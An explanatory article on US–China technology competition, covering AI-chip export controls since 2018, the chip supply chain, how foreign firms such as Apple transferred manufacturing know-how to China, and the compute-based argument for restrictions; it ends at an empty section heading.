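# US–China Technology Competition and the Dispute over Decoupling

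## What decoupling means and what has been restricted

The United States and China have the two largest economies in the world, and over some thirty years their technology industries came to depend on each other. American firms designed phones and computers that Chinese factories assembled. Chinese students worked in American laboratories, and sales to Chinese customers helped fund American chip companies' research. Since 2018 the US government has been undoing part of this, mainly by limiting which chips, machines and software anyone may sell to China. The Chinese government has been trying to do without American suppliers.

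Decoupling is the common name for the deliberate reduction of trade, investment, research and supply links between two economies, here in advanced technology. The word makes the process sound easier than it is. In *On Decoupling*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, Jon Bateman (2020) remarks that it brings to mind someone unplugging a cable. Bateman prefers "disentanglement", because the two countries' technologies rely on the same global networks of suppliers and nobody can separate them without breaking some of the connections.

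Decoupling is also a matter of degree. *U.S.-China Technological “Decoupling”* (Bateman 2022) describes a partial separation that is already well under way, with Washington as a primary driver and Beijing, other governments and private firms all taking part. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, complains in the foreword that almost everyone he talks to in Washington wants "some degree" of separation, but almost nobody will say whether that means cutting 15 per cent of the ties or 85.

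### De-risking and the small yard

Two milder phrases have grown up around decoupling, and politicians often use them to say what they are not doing.

"De-risking" became a popular term in March 2023, when Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said that Europe should de-risk from China rather than decouple from it. The Biden administration adopted the term within weeks. It usually means that a government identifies imports it could not do without in a crisis, such as medicines, battery materials or basic chips, finds other suppliers for them, and leaves the rest of the trade alone. Chinese officials have tended to treat the term as a politer name for decoupling.

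"Small yard, high fence" mostly concerns what a country sells. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, used the phrase for a policy of strictly controlling only a few technologies. The policy restricts advanced chips and the machines that make them, but not soybeans, aircraft parts or ordinary laptops. A country could follow both policies at once and still trade heavily with China. Either one can also drift into broad decoupling if officials keep finding new risks or extending the controls, and much of the dispute is over whether that has already happened.

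### How an AI chip is made

Most of the restrictions apply to the processors that train and run large AI models. Making these processors takes four main steps, and no country does all of them.

Making an AI chip begins with design. The typical AI chip is a graphics processing unit, or GPU, which Nvidia, the Californian company that dominates the market, first developed for computer games. An AI model requires a very large number of multiplications and additions on grids of numbers, and a GPU does thousands of these at once, while an ordinary processor does a few at a time. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) report in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that the specialised units Nvidia introduced in 2017 could each multiply two four-by-four grids and add a third in a single tick of the chip's clock, a total of 64 multiply-and-add operations. Engineers describe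 such circuits in code, and specialised software turns the code into a layout of tens of billions of transistors.

Then a factory prints the layout onto silicon. A machine projects the pattern onto a wafer with a light-sensitive coating, other machines etch away the exposed parts and deposit new material, and the cycle repeats for dozens of layers. A finer pattern fits more transistors. Older machines use ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, while EUV lithography uses 13.5 nanometres. Every EUV machine comes from one Dutch company, ASML. A factory without EUV can still print quite fine patterns by exposing the same layer several times, but this takes more steps and usually ruins more chips. The printing machine also limits the size of a single chip. Nvidia has reached that limit, as Del Sozzo and colleagues explain, and since 2024 it has joined two pieces of silicon into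 one processor.

The processor also needs memory that can supply data fast enough to keep it busy. Makers therefore place high-bandwidth memory (HBM) next to the GPU. HBM is a vertical stack of memory chips with a very wide connection to the processor. Memory has improved much more slowly than processor speed. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the speed of Nvidia's best data-centre chips at 16-bit arithmetic doubled every 1.43 years, while the size and bandwidth of their memory took 3.3 to 3.4 years to double. Over a decade, those rates would increase speed about 130-fold and memory size and bandwidth about 8-fold. A country that can make decent processors but cannot get HBM will therefore have chips that are idle much of the time.

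Packaging is the last step. A plant mounts the processor and its memory stacks on a shared base with extremely fine wiring, and the finished part goes into a server. Packaging used to be a cheap part of chipmaking, but it has become a bottleneck for AI chips. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) lists packaging, memory and factory capacity among the things that have not kept up with demand.

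| Step | Leading firms | Where they are based |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD | United States |
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens EDA | United States, with one German owner |
| EUV machines | ASML | Netherlands |
| Etching, deposition and inspection tools | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, Tokyo Electron | United States, Japan |
| Wafers and light-sensitive coatings | Shin-Etsu, Sumco, JSR, Tokyo Ohka | Japan |
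| Printing the most advanced chips | TSMC, with Samsung and Intel behind it | Taiwan, South Korea, United States |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Taiwan |

A chokepoint is an input that few suppliers can make, so whoever controls it can deny it to others. Nearly every row of the table lists a chokepoint, but the United States controls only some of them outright. It has the designers, the design software and many of the factory tools, while the EUV machines are Dutch, the best factories are Taiwanese and most of the memory is Korean. To keep advanced chips or the means of making them out of China, Washington needs either the agreement of these other governments or a law that reaches into their territory, and it has used both.

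### How the law reaches a chip

US restrictions include export controls, tariffs, visa bans, limits on investment and orders to sell off a company. These are separate tools, though journalists tend to write of "sanctions" and "blacklists" as if they were one thing. Bateman gives the example of SenseTime and Hytera, two of the Chinese technology firms that US controls hit hardest, which had no restrictions in common as of 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the three tools that matter most for chips.

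The basic export control is the licence requirement. Most American goods can be exported without a licence. BIS keeps a list of those that may need one, depending on the item, the destination, the buyer and the use. For AI chips, the test is largely based on "total processing performance", which BIS calculates by multiplying the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its total processing performance is a little under 16,000.

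When a sale does need a licence, the outcome depends heavily on the standard officials use to review the application. Under a "presumption of denial", they refuse unless the applicant can show a reason to approve, while under "case-by-case review" they start with no presumption either way. By changing the standard, BIS can open or close a trade worth billions without changing its list.

The Entity List restricts exports by buyer rather than by product. It names foreign organisations that exporters need a licence to supply, and BIS often refuses that licence. After the Chinese telecoms company Huawei was added, the law firm Akin Gump told clients in *Commerce Adds Huawei, Its Non-US Affiliates Worldwide and Others* (2019) that all commodities, software and technology subject to US export rules now needed a licence before going to a listed Huawei company, and that BIS would presume denial.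 Even a harmless part that could go to another Chinese buyer without a licence needs one if the buyer is on the list.

Both tools would be fairly weak if they applied only to items in or from the United States, since most of the chips are made in Taiwan. The foreign direct product rule therefore extends US export law to an item made abroad if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. Almost every advanced chip fits that description, because designers use American software and factories use American tools.

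TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan. A distributor that wants to fly H200s directly from Taipei to Shenzhen needs a licence from Washington, even though the chips never enter the United States, and it would probably not get one. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026), a law firm's briefing, notes that BIS still presumes denial for H200s shipped from abroad, although it now reviews the same chips more favourably when they are shipped from the United States. An H200 therefore has a better chance of reaching Shenzhen if it is sent to the United States first.

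### The rules since 2018

Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act in August 2018. For years the government had run its export controls under emergency powers because the older statute had lapsed, and the new law gave them a permanent legal basis. It also expanded the Commerce Department's authority to restrict sensitive technology on national security grounds, according to *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne.

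The first major target was Huawei. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the company and 68 of its non-US affiliates on the Entity List, effective 16 May 2019, and added 46 more affiliates that August. Huawei could still have chips it designed made in Taiwan, so in 2020 BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to cover those chips, and TSMC stopped supplying the company that September.

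**October 2022 to January 2025.** On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration extended export controls from individual companies to a whole class of technology. The new rules required licences for the most powerful AI chips bound for China, whoever the buyer was, and for the tools a Chinese factory would need to make advanced chips. They also barred Americans from helping such factories without permission. The Netherlands and Japan, which make tools that American firms do not, introduced their own controls in 2023. The Dutch government had kept EUV machines out of China since 2019.

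Nvidia slowed the connections between its chips to get under the 2022 threshold and sold the result to China. BIS rewrote the threshold in October 2023 to catch those chips. Nvidia then built the H20, which was legal to sell. It has excellent memory but roughly 15 per cent of the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's flagship chip at the time. In December 2024 BIS put controls on HBM too. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips that sorted countries into tiers. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

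In April 2025 the new administration told Nvidia that even the H20 needed an export licence. Sales stopped at once, and Nvidia wrote off billions of dollars of stock. The administration reversed the decision in July. In August it emerged that Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from such chips in China in return for the licences. Nobody had openly charged for an export licence in this way before.

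President Trump announced a much larger change on 8 December, after meeting President Xi Jinping in South Korea in October. He said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25 per cent. The H200 is several times faster than the H20 and belongs to the Hopper family, which was one generation behind Nvidia's best at the time.

BIS turned the announcement into law with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January. The rule replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200 and its equivalents. JD Supra, a legal news service, gives the ceiling as a total processing performance of 21,000, which also covers AMD's rival chip, the MI325X. To qualify, a chip must already be on sale in the United States, an independent laboratory there must test it, and the Chinese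 buyer must have procedures for screening its own customers.

The US government collects the 25 per cent as a tariff when the chips enter the United States from Taiwan for testing, before they go on to China. It may tax them as imports because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that this single revision of licensing policy cuts the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6-fold to 3.54-fold. The H200 still needs a licence, so the smaller figure holds only for chips that BIS approves and that are delivered.

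Few chips reached China after the rule. From December 2025 to May 2026, companies asked to ship more than 3.4 million chips to China and the Commerce Department approved 879,000, according to licensing data that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November. About 272,000 of the approved chips were for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, all of which the Pentagon lists as backed by the Chinese military. But in July a Commerce official had told the committee that "very few" had shipped. A later report carried by AsiaOne said several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each.

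Much of the obstruction came from China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), also from Reuters, reports that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing, which wants its companies to depend less on American technology, had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Nvidia reported sales of $2.4 billion in licensed Hopper products to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October. If that revenue had paid for the whole Hong Kong stock, each chip would have cost $4,000, a small fraction of any plausible price. Either most of the stock was counted as sales in other quarters, or most of it has not yet been paid for, or the estimate is too high. On 17 November Nvidia said that it had stopped shipping the licensed chips to China, and gave no reason.

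Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, their third meeting of the year. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports warm words, a brief hug, and no settlement on AI chips or export controls. A trade truce from their earlier meetings runs until 10 January 2027. The day they met, a new BIS rule took effect that limits Chinese companies' use of American chips in rented data centres abroad. The rule also formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The firm's lawyers see a long trend towards tighter control since October 2022, "albeit in fits and starts". That seems a fair description, since Trump first banned sales of the H20 to China, then allowed them, then allowed sales of a much better chip.

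Things have not settled since. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who had lobbied for months for the H200 sales, resigned in November in a scandal over an alleged Chinese spy. He returned to the job within weeks, and on 3 December he answered senators' questions about chip smuggling. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) write in *No Red Flags*, a newsletter from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, that Washington has begun to escalate and that more bills are on the way.

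### What the restrictions are for

Bateman counts nine aims that officials have cited to defend these measures, including stopping espionage, punishing unfair trade practices and denying support to repression. Four of these come up constantly in the argument over chips.

One aim is to keep American technology out of the Chinese military. Biden restricted advanced chips partly because he feared they would greatly strengthen China's armed forces. But AI chips are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses, and the processor that trains a shopping assistant can equally well train a system for picking targets. An army may also need rather few chips, so a control that stops nine in ten might still fail. Judged by this aim, the 272,000 approvals for companies on the Pentagon's list look very bad.

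Another aim is to stay ahead. Leaks matter less for this aim, because it depends on each side's total computing capacity. Sullivan said in September 2022 that it was no longer enough to be a couple of generations in front, and that the United States had to keep as large a lead as possible in certain technologies. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the November 2026 rule because it would "help protect America's lead in the AI race" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). But the people who loosened the rules also appeal to American strength. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said in the bureau's announcement of the January rule that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The reasoning is roughly that Chinese developers who build on Nvidia's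 chips are not building up a Chinese competitor. Moolenaar and Kessler may want much the same thing but disagree about what Chinese firms do when they cannot buy American chips.

Reducing America's own dependence is a different aim, and export controls do little for it directly. It concerns goods the United States buys, such as the masks and gloves that ran short in 2020, the minerals that China refines, and the chips made in Taiwan, which China claims. The main tools are subsidies and new suppliers. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, for instance, set aside about $52 billion to bring chip manufacturing and research to the United States. Someone can support that spending and still think the ban on selling chips to China is a serious mistake.

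Another motive is leverage, the use of chips to get something else from Beijing. Trump has added an economic motive. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* quotes him as saying the H200 policy would "support American jobs, strengthen U.S. Manufacturing, and benefit American taxpayers."

These aims conflict. In 2020 Bateman pointed to the campaign against Huawei, which was meant to cut off the company's supply of chips but would also weaken the American chip industry that had been selling to it. Denial and leverage conflict even more sharply. A chip control meant to limit Chinese weapons designers' computing power has to stay in place whatever Beijing offers, whereas one meant as leverage is useful only as long as Washington is prepared to lift it. Selling H200s after a good summit is therefore an intended result of a policy of leverage but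 a breach of a policy of denial.

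## How foreign companies passed technology to China

Defenders of the restrictions often begin by arguing that the United States has a technological rival today because American, European and Japanese companies spent some thirty years training Chinese firms. The foreign companies moved production to China for the cheap labour and shared designs to get into the Chinese market, and Chinese firms learned enough from them to take their customers.

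Observers disagree about whom to blame for the transfer. The US Trade Representative (USTR), the president's chief trade negotiator, blamed the Chinese government in a March 2018 report under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the United States retaliate against unfair trade practices. Marco Rubio, then a Republican senator, faulted both sides in January 2025, telling fellow senators that the West had welcomed the Chinese Communist Party into the global order and that the Party had then lied, cheated, hacked and stolen its way to superpower status. Patrick McGee, a *Financial Times* journalist, describes a mostly legal and voluntary transfer in *Apple in China* (2025). He still calls it "a geopolitical event, like the fall of the Berlin Wall", in a passage quoted in *How Apple turbocharged China's development*, a newsletter from American public radio's Planet Money. If McGee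 is right, stricter policing of theft would not have prevented the transfer.

Technology transfer is the passing of know-how from one firm or country to another. Some know-how can be written down in a patent or blueprint, but a lot of it can't. An engineer who has shaped glass for ten years can often tell from a crack which machine setting has drifted, and a new factory gets that kind of knowledge mostly by having such an engineer work there.

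### Joint ventures and licences

A quid pro quo rule requires foreign firms to share ownership or technology with a local partner in return for access to the market. Cars are the standard example. From 1994, China's car policy let a foreign carmaker own at most half of a Chinese car factory, so Volkswagen and General Motors both built cars with SAIC, a company owned by the city of Shanghai. The foreign partner brought a car model and a production line. Chinese engineers and managers learned to run the line, and local parts makers had to meet foreign standards to sell to it. Later, some of these engineers and managers took jobs at Chinese brands, and the parts makers sold to those brands too. A foreign carmaker could keep its newest engine at home, but it could hardly prevent local staff from learning how to run a plant. Economists have since measured how these partnerships affected the quality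 of Chinese cars.

When China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2001, it promised to stop demanding technology as a condition of approving investments. According to the Section 301 report, officials kept demanding it informally. They asked in person, or let a licence application stall until the foreign company reached an understanding with its partner. Such demands are hard to prove, and companies that depended on the same officials had good reason not to complain in public.

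Licensing transfers designs for a fee. The best-known Chinese case is high-speed rail. In 2004 the railway ministry invited bids for trains that could run at 200 kilometres an hour, on condition that each foreign bidder had a Chinese partner and taught that partner to build the trains. Kawasaki of Japan and its partners won an order for 60 trains. They shipped three complete and six as kits, which the Chinese partner, Sifang, assembled. Sifang then built the other 51.

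The ministry was also the only large buyer, so it could play the foreign companies off against each other. Siemens held out for a higher price in 2004, won no contract, and returned the next year with a lower offer. By 2010 Sifang had a much faster train in service. Kawasaki's executives complained that it was largely their train with small changes, while Chinese officials said their engineers had absorbed the foreign design and improved it. These accounts do not necessarily conflict. Sifang's parent company is now part of CRRC, the largest train maker in the world.

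Chinese law also favored the Chinese side in these deals. Any improvement to a licensed technology belonged to whoever made it, whatever the contract said, and a joint venture could keep using its foreign partner's technology after the agreement expired. USTR's *Section 301 Investigation Fact Sheet* says these rules deprived American companies of the ability to set market-based terms. China repealed them in March 2019, a year after the report.

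### Buying, hiring and stealing

A Chinese company can also buy the foreign firm. A123 Systems, a Massachusetts maker of lithium-ion batteries, had won a federal grant of about $249 million before it went bankrupt in 2012. Wanxiang, a Chinese maker of car parts, made the highest bid and bought most of the company a few months later for about $257 million. USTR complains that the Chinese government directs and finances purchases like this to get technology. In 2018, Congress gave the US government wider powers to block them.

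Engineers who had worked for foreign companies also brought know-how to China. Gerald Yin left China to study, earned a doctorate in California, and worked for Intel and then for the chip-equipment makers Lam Research and Applied Materials. In 2004 he went to Shanghai with a group of colleagues and founded AMEC, which makes machines that etch patterns into chips. Applied Materials sued, and the two companies settled in 2010. Governments can do little to prevent this kind of transfer unless they stop people from moving, which can backfire. The United States deported the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen in 1955 on suspicion of communism, and he later led China's missile programme.

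Theft ranges from bribing an employee to hacking. Sinovel, a Chinese maker of wind turbines, paid an engineer at its American supplier AMSC for the software that controlled the turbines, then stopped buying from AMSC, which lost about 700 jobs. An American jury convicted Sinovel in 2018. In 2010, Westinghouse was building four nuclear reactors in China and already negotiating what technology it would hand over when, according to a US indictment, a Chinese army officer hacked the company and stole designs for the pipes.

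According to the fact sheet, government economists estimated that all the practices USTR complained of cost the United States an average of $50 billion a year over three years. The United States, one side in the dispute, used this estimate to support 25 per cent tariffs on about $50 billion of Chinese goods that same summer. Those tariffs are still in place, and USTR has begun a second four-year review of them. In *USTR Initiates Second Four-Year Review of Section 301 China Technology Transfer Tariffs*, the law firm Steptoe expects USTR to keep them.

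The Section 301 findings leave out contract manufacturing, in which one company designs a product and pays another to make it. Such a deal involves no coercion or theft. McGee claims that China learned more from this ordinary arrangement than people in Washington realised.

### What Apple taught its suppliers

Apple came late to outsourcing. It made most of its own computers until the late 1990s, when it nearly went bankrupt and began to hire contractors on three continents. Production then moved to China because manufacturing there was cheaper and faster. The share of Apple's products made in mainland China rose from none in 1999 to virtually all by 2009.

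Most electronics companies design products that existing factories can make. Apple designed the product first, and its manufacturing design engineers then worked out how to build it, if necessary by teaching a factory to do something no factory had done before. In the Hoover Institution's December 2025 podcast *How iPhones Built A Superpower With Patrick McGee*, McGee says these engineers travelled from factory to factory, installed machines, loaded them with Apple's own software and trained the staff. Apple's specialists also found techniques in Germany, Austria and Japan, some from watchmaking, and scaled them up in China.

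The iPhone's glass screen shows how this worked. When Steve Jobs announced the phone in January 2007, its screen was plastic. After his keys scratched it, he demanded glass, with less than six months left before the phone went on sale. Corning, an American company, had a suitable glass, but Apple still needed a way to cut, shape and temper it and make it respond to touch. China Books Review's *How the iPhone was Made in China* (2025), an excerpt from McGee's book, describes how Apple's engineers, some of whom slept in the factory, worked this out with two suppliers, Lens Technology in mainland China and TPK, a Taiwanese firm with a factory in Xiamen. They found ways to etch circuits on both sides of a sheet of glass, when the usual process etched only one, and to bond the display, touch sensor and cover into a single piece.

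Little of this showed up in the statistics. Two scholars calculated that Chinese labour accounted for just 3.6 per cent, or about $6.50, of the iPhone's $179 wholesale cost. They were counting what was inside the phone, and McGee objects that the important Chinese contribution was in the machines and methods used to make it. In one year, Apple bought more than 10,000 computer-controlled cutting machines to carve laptop bodies out of solid aluminium.

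Foxconn, the Taiwanese company that assembled most of Apple's products in China, used the work to train its staff, even as its net profit margin fell under pressure from Apple, from 10.6 per cent in 2000 to 2.4 per cent in 2011. In *Apple in China*, a ChinaTalk podcast interview, McGee says Apple's engineers would return to a Foxconn factory and recognise no one. Foxconn's founder, Terry Gou, had moved the people they had trained to better-paying work for customers such as Dell and brought in new workers for them to train.

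Apple's own policy pushed its suppliers to work for its competitors. It told them to depend on Apple for no more than half of their business, because a supplier that had built a factory for one iPhone part could go bankrupt if the next design dropped that part, and Apple would get the blame. In WBUR's *Did Apple empower China?*, a radio interview, McGee says that Lens and others took their new skills to Huawei, Xiaomi and other phone makers, which together now have about 55 per cent of the world market. When Apple released a phone with a nearly edge-to-edge screen in November 2017, all four big Chinese brands had something similar within about five months.

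Some of Apple's suppliers already had experience, though. Lens had about 1,000 people making small glass screens for Motorola before the iPhone existed. Kyle Chan, a researcher on Chinese industry who took part in the ChinaTalk interview, calls the record "a mixed bag". Apple developed some suppliers, which then helped the Chinese brands, while others were already supplying Oppo and Vivo when Apple found them. McGee agrees that nobody planned the move to China and that Apple's suppliers were already going there. He interviewed more than 200 people who had worked with Apple, many of them engineers who went to China to teach and may well remember what they taught better than what they learned.

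McGee goes further and suggests that the same training is a main reason China is so good at electric cars, because an electric car is "a smartphone on wheels". This claim is much more speculative. Batteries are one good link between the two industries. Robin Zeng's first battery company, ATL, licensed an American design around 2000, fixed a fault that made the cells swell, and later supplied Apple's iPod. Zeng's next company, CATL, is now the world's largest maker of car batteries. But China also subsidized car batteries for years, and McGee's evidence from phone factories cannot separate the effect of the training from that of the subsidies.

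### What McGee's figures count

Three numbers from the book have travelled much further than the story about glass.

In 2021 The Information's *Inside Tim Cook's Secret $275 Billion Deal with Chinese Authorities* revealed that Apple had signed an agreement with China's main economic planning agency in 2016. According to Chandler and Barrett's *Tim Cook's secret deal with Beijing is a controversial case study* (2021), Apple promised five years of investments, business deals and worker training, which its internal documents valued at more than $275 billion. It also promised to help Chinese manufacturers develop "the most advanced manufacturing technologies". The deal was not binding, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Pixel Envy's *Tim Cook Engineered a $275 Billion Deal With China in 2016*. In Sourcery's *Apple in China*, McGee explains that Apple calculated the figure by multiplying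 its existing annual spending by five.

The annual figure, $55 billion for 2015, also came from Apple. After state television attacked the company in March 2013, Apple came to fear that China would ban its products or force it into joint ventures. It had none, while Samsung had about three dozen. A group of senior Apple staff in China therefore set out to show Beijing how much the company was already contributing. Chinese rules let carmakers count the cost of training workers on a new production line as investment. Apple argued that it was always training workers because it redesigned everything every year, so it counted large amounts of factory wages along with the machinery, but not the cost of components.

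The $55 billion is a real estimate, but it covers much more than most people mean by investment. Apple's accounts for that year show about $11 billion spent on property, plant and equipment worldwide. Even if all of that had gone to China, four-fifths of the $55 billion must have been something else, presumably mostly wages. Apple also had a strong motive to make the number large. McGee concedes that the method is open to dispute, but says the argument is with Apple and with Beijing, which accepted it. His favourite comparison, that Apple was spending a whole CHIPS Act every year, compares a company's wage bill with a government subsidy. The book's figure of $7.3 billion for the machinery Apple owned in China in 2012 is much closer to the ordinary meaning of investment.

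The third number is probably a misunderstanding. The book says that Apple, by its own estimate, "has trained at least 28 million workers" since 2008, and WBUR's presenter took this to mean 28 million Chinese workers trained in high tech and manufacturing. Apple's *People and Environment in Our Supply Chain* (2024) reports more than 28 million people trained since 2008, but they are employees of suppliers in every country, and the training was about their rights at work. This is very likely the source of McGee's figure, since the number and starting year match so closely. Apple's *People and Environment in Our Supply Chain* (2026) reports 33 million.

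In its 2024 report, Apple separately counted about 7 million people worldwide who had taken technical training, professional development or "enrichment courses". About 25,000 had joined a programme for automation technicians.

McGee's main argument mostly holds up, because the glass case depended on a small number of engineers in one supplier's factory, not on mass training in workplace rights. But the 28 million figure includes that training, so it does not measure how much manufacturing skill Apple gave China.

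### Why the companies went along

Each company had good commercial reasons for passing technology to China. In 2013, for example, Android phones were taking over the market, and investors doubted that Tim Cook could replace Steve Jobs at Apple, who had died some eighteen months earlier. Building a second supply chain in India or Mexico would have taken Apple years and a great deal of money. McGee thinks Apple should have done it anyway, but admits that he is judging in hindsight.

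Choices that make sense for each company can add up to a bad result. In a hypothetical industry, ten companies make the same kind of machine. Any one of them can earn an extra $10 million in China by teaching a local partner, but the stronger competition that follows will cost each of the ten $3 million. Teaching leaves a company $7 million better off than not teaching, whatever the other nine do. But if all ten teach, each gains $10 million and loses $30 million. Companies end up worse off in this way only if the combined harm exceeds the combined gain. The example also fits carmakers and train makers better than Apple, which made enormous profits. The harm McGee worries about falls mainly on the United States and does not appear in any company's accounts.

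Governments would normally be responsible for weighing such a harm, but Western governments wanted the trade. When Bill Clinton argued in March 2000 for letting China into the WTO, he said American companies would at last be able to sell there without moving their factories or handing over technology. He also expected economic freedom to bring political freedom, and joked that China's attempts to control the internet were like trying to nail jelly to a wall. That May, the House of Representatives approved normal trade relations by 237 votes to 197. Leaders of both parties shared Clinton's hope, so the policy is hard to blame on one faction. McGee also thinks officials in Washington had no idea how much Apple was teaching its suppliers.

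### Who gained

The Internet Governance Project is a group of internet policy scholars around Milton Mueller at Georgia Tech. Its *A review of Apple in China* praises McGee's research but rejects his conclusion. The review argues that Apple got quality and scale it could not have found at home, while Chinese firms gained knowledge. Workers who had been very poor in the countryside got better wages, though they worked twelve-hour days, and customers everywhere got better phones. The exchange also produced new competitors instead of a monopoly, which the reviewer thinks is how a market ought to work. On this reading, Apple's $55 billion is an argument for globalisation, since no government programme had achieved anything like it.

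The reviewer also dismisses complaints that trade failed to make China democratic. In a 1996 book, he and a co-author argued that the party was using market reforms to keep people prosperous and itself in power. He says that after the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989, nobody who looked carefully had reason to expect anything else. He asks whether critics would really prefer an "isolated, dirt-poor Maoist state".

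This account of who got richer is convincing, and McGee hardly disputes it. He told ChinaTalk that if history stopped today, everyone would have had a great deal. He is worried about power. Two countries can both gain from a trade while one gains more of what it would need in a war, and better phones for consumers do not show whether that happened. The review grants that foreign investment has made the Chinese state "stronger in some ways", but treats this as a problem for foreign policy. It does not say what foreign policy could do about factories and skills that are already in China.

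The reviewer also denies that China has "captured" Apple, because Beijing makes much the same demands of every company. Even if it does, a company finds those demands harder to refuse when it has nowhere else to go. McGee says that when Apple tries to set up production in India, Beijing blocks shipments of the machinery, and the Chinese engineers who know how to run it cannot get visas. The open, competitive market that the review recommends would let both the machinery and the engineers go to India.

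## The case for restricting technology flows

People who want tighter restrictions often treat the history of outsourcing as a warning. *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook*, from the conservative think tank American Compass, recalls the argument in 1999 that if American firms stayed out of China, the Chinese would quickly develop alternatives. American Compass calls the same argument "unforgivable" today because, it says, everyone now knows that China pushes foreign firms out once it has their technology.

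An old mistake does not show that restrictions would work now, though. The full case needs five claims, and all of them have to hold:

1. Computing power largely decides which country leads in AI.
2. A lead in AI brings military and intelligence advantages.
3. Whatever AI Chinese companies have, the Chinese military can get.
4. The United States and its allies control things China needs for computing power and cannot soon replace.
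5. Withholding those things therefore gives the United States a lead, and the lead is worth having.

### Why compute

Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy in Biden's National Security Council and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), argues that hardware is the only requirement for building AI in which either country has a really big advantage, and that the United States holds it. In Lindsay's *Are We Ready?*, a CFR podcast, he estimates that China has four times as many good engineers as the United States. He says China also has at least as much data, algorithms that are about as good, and companies that put new products to use faster.

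That explains why Washington chose chips, but it does not show that chips decide who leads. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, tries to show this in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He starts from scaling laws, the finding that AI models get steadily better as developers spend more on training them. In his made-up example, a $1 million model solves 20 per cent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 per cent and a $100 million model 60 per cent, so each tenfold increase in spending adds 20 points. If someone then finds a trick that halves the cost of training, a company that still spends $10 million gets a model that would have cost $20 million before, which solves about 46 per cent of the tasks. But a rival with the same trick and ten times the budget is still 20 points ahead.

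By the same reasoning, a shortage of chips delays a lab's progress. Amodei guesses that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given result to about a quarter each year. At that rate, a lab with a tenth of the leader's computing power could match the leader's current model in about 20 months, but by then the leader would have a better one.

Amodei was responding to the many people who took R1, a cheap and capable model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as proof that the controls had failed. Its release had just caused Nvidia's share price to fall by about 17 per cent. Amodei said that DeepSeek had substantial computing power, reportedly 50,000 Nvidia chips worth about $1 billion, or perhaps a third to a half of what a major American lab had. He added that the controls were meant to keep China from getting millions of chips, and that smugglers could hide $1 billion of trade but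 not $100 billion.

The point about smuggling looks weaker now. *AI and the American Dream* (Feith, 2026), Senate testimony by a former Trump administration official, cites an estimate that smugglers had brought China the equivalent of about 660,000 H100s (Nvidia's best chip of 2022) by the end of 2025. Feith wants stricter enforcement and agrees with Amodei that compute will probably be decisive. His best evidence is that executives at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek complain publicly of chip shortages.

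Anthropic has a commercial interest in export controls. It competes with DeepSeek, so controls that hold back Chinese labs protect its sales, and they also leave more chips for American buyers, including Anthropic. In April 2025 Anthropic formally urged the government to keep and strengthen the AI Diffusion Rule, partly so that "American firms" would build the coming data centres. Amodei mentions the rivalry in his essay but sets it aside. Readers can check his arithmetic, but they have to trust his statement that Anthropic's model was well ahead of DeepSeek's in internal tests. Nvidia, which would like to sell to China, opposes the controls.

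*Securing the AGI Laurel*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, raises a good objection to the compute argument. It credits the United States with about three times as many AI chips as China, but argues that national totals are the wrong measure because China only has to gather enough chips in one lab to match the best American one. China seems to have enough for a training run of about 100,000 chips. McGuire partly answers this objection in *China's AI Chip Deficit* (December 2025), which calculates that the computing power behind a leading training run has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018. If that continued, a run that needs 100,000 chips today would need the equivalent of about 1.8 million in two years. China would have to keep finding more chips, and it would need still more to run the finished models.

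### From Chinese companies to the Chinese army

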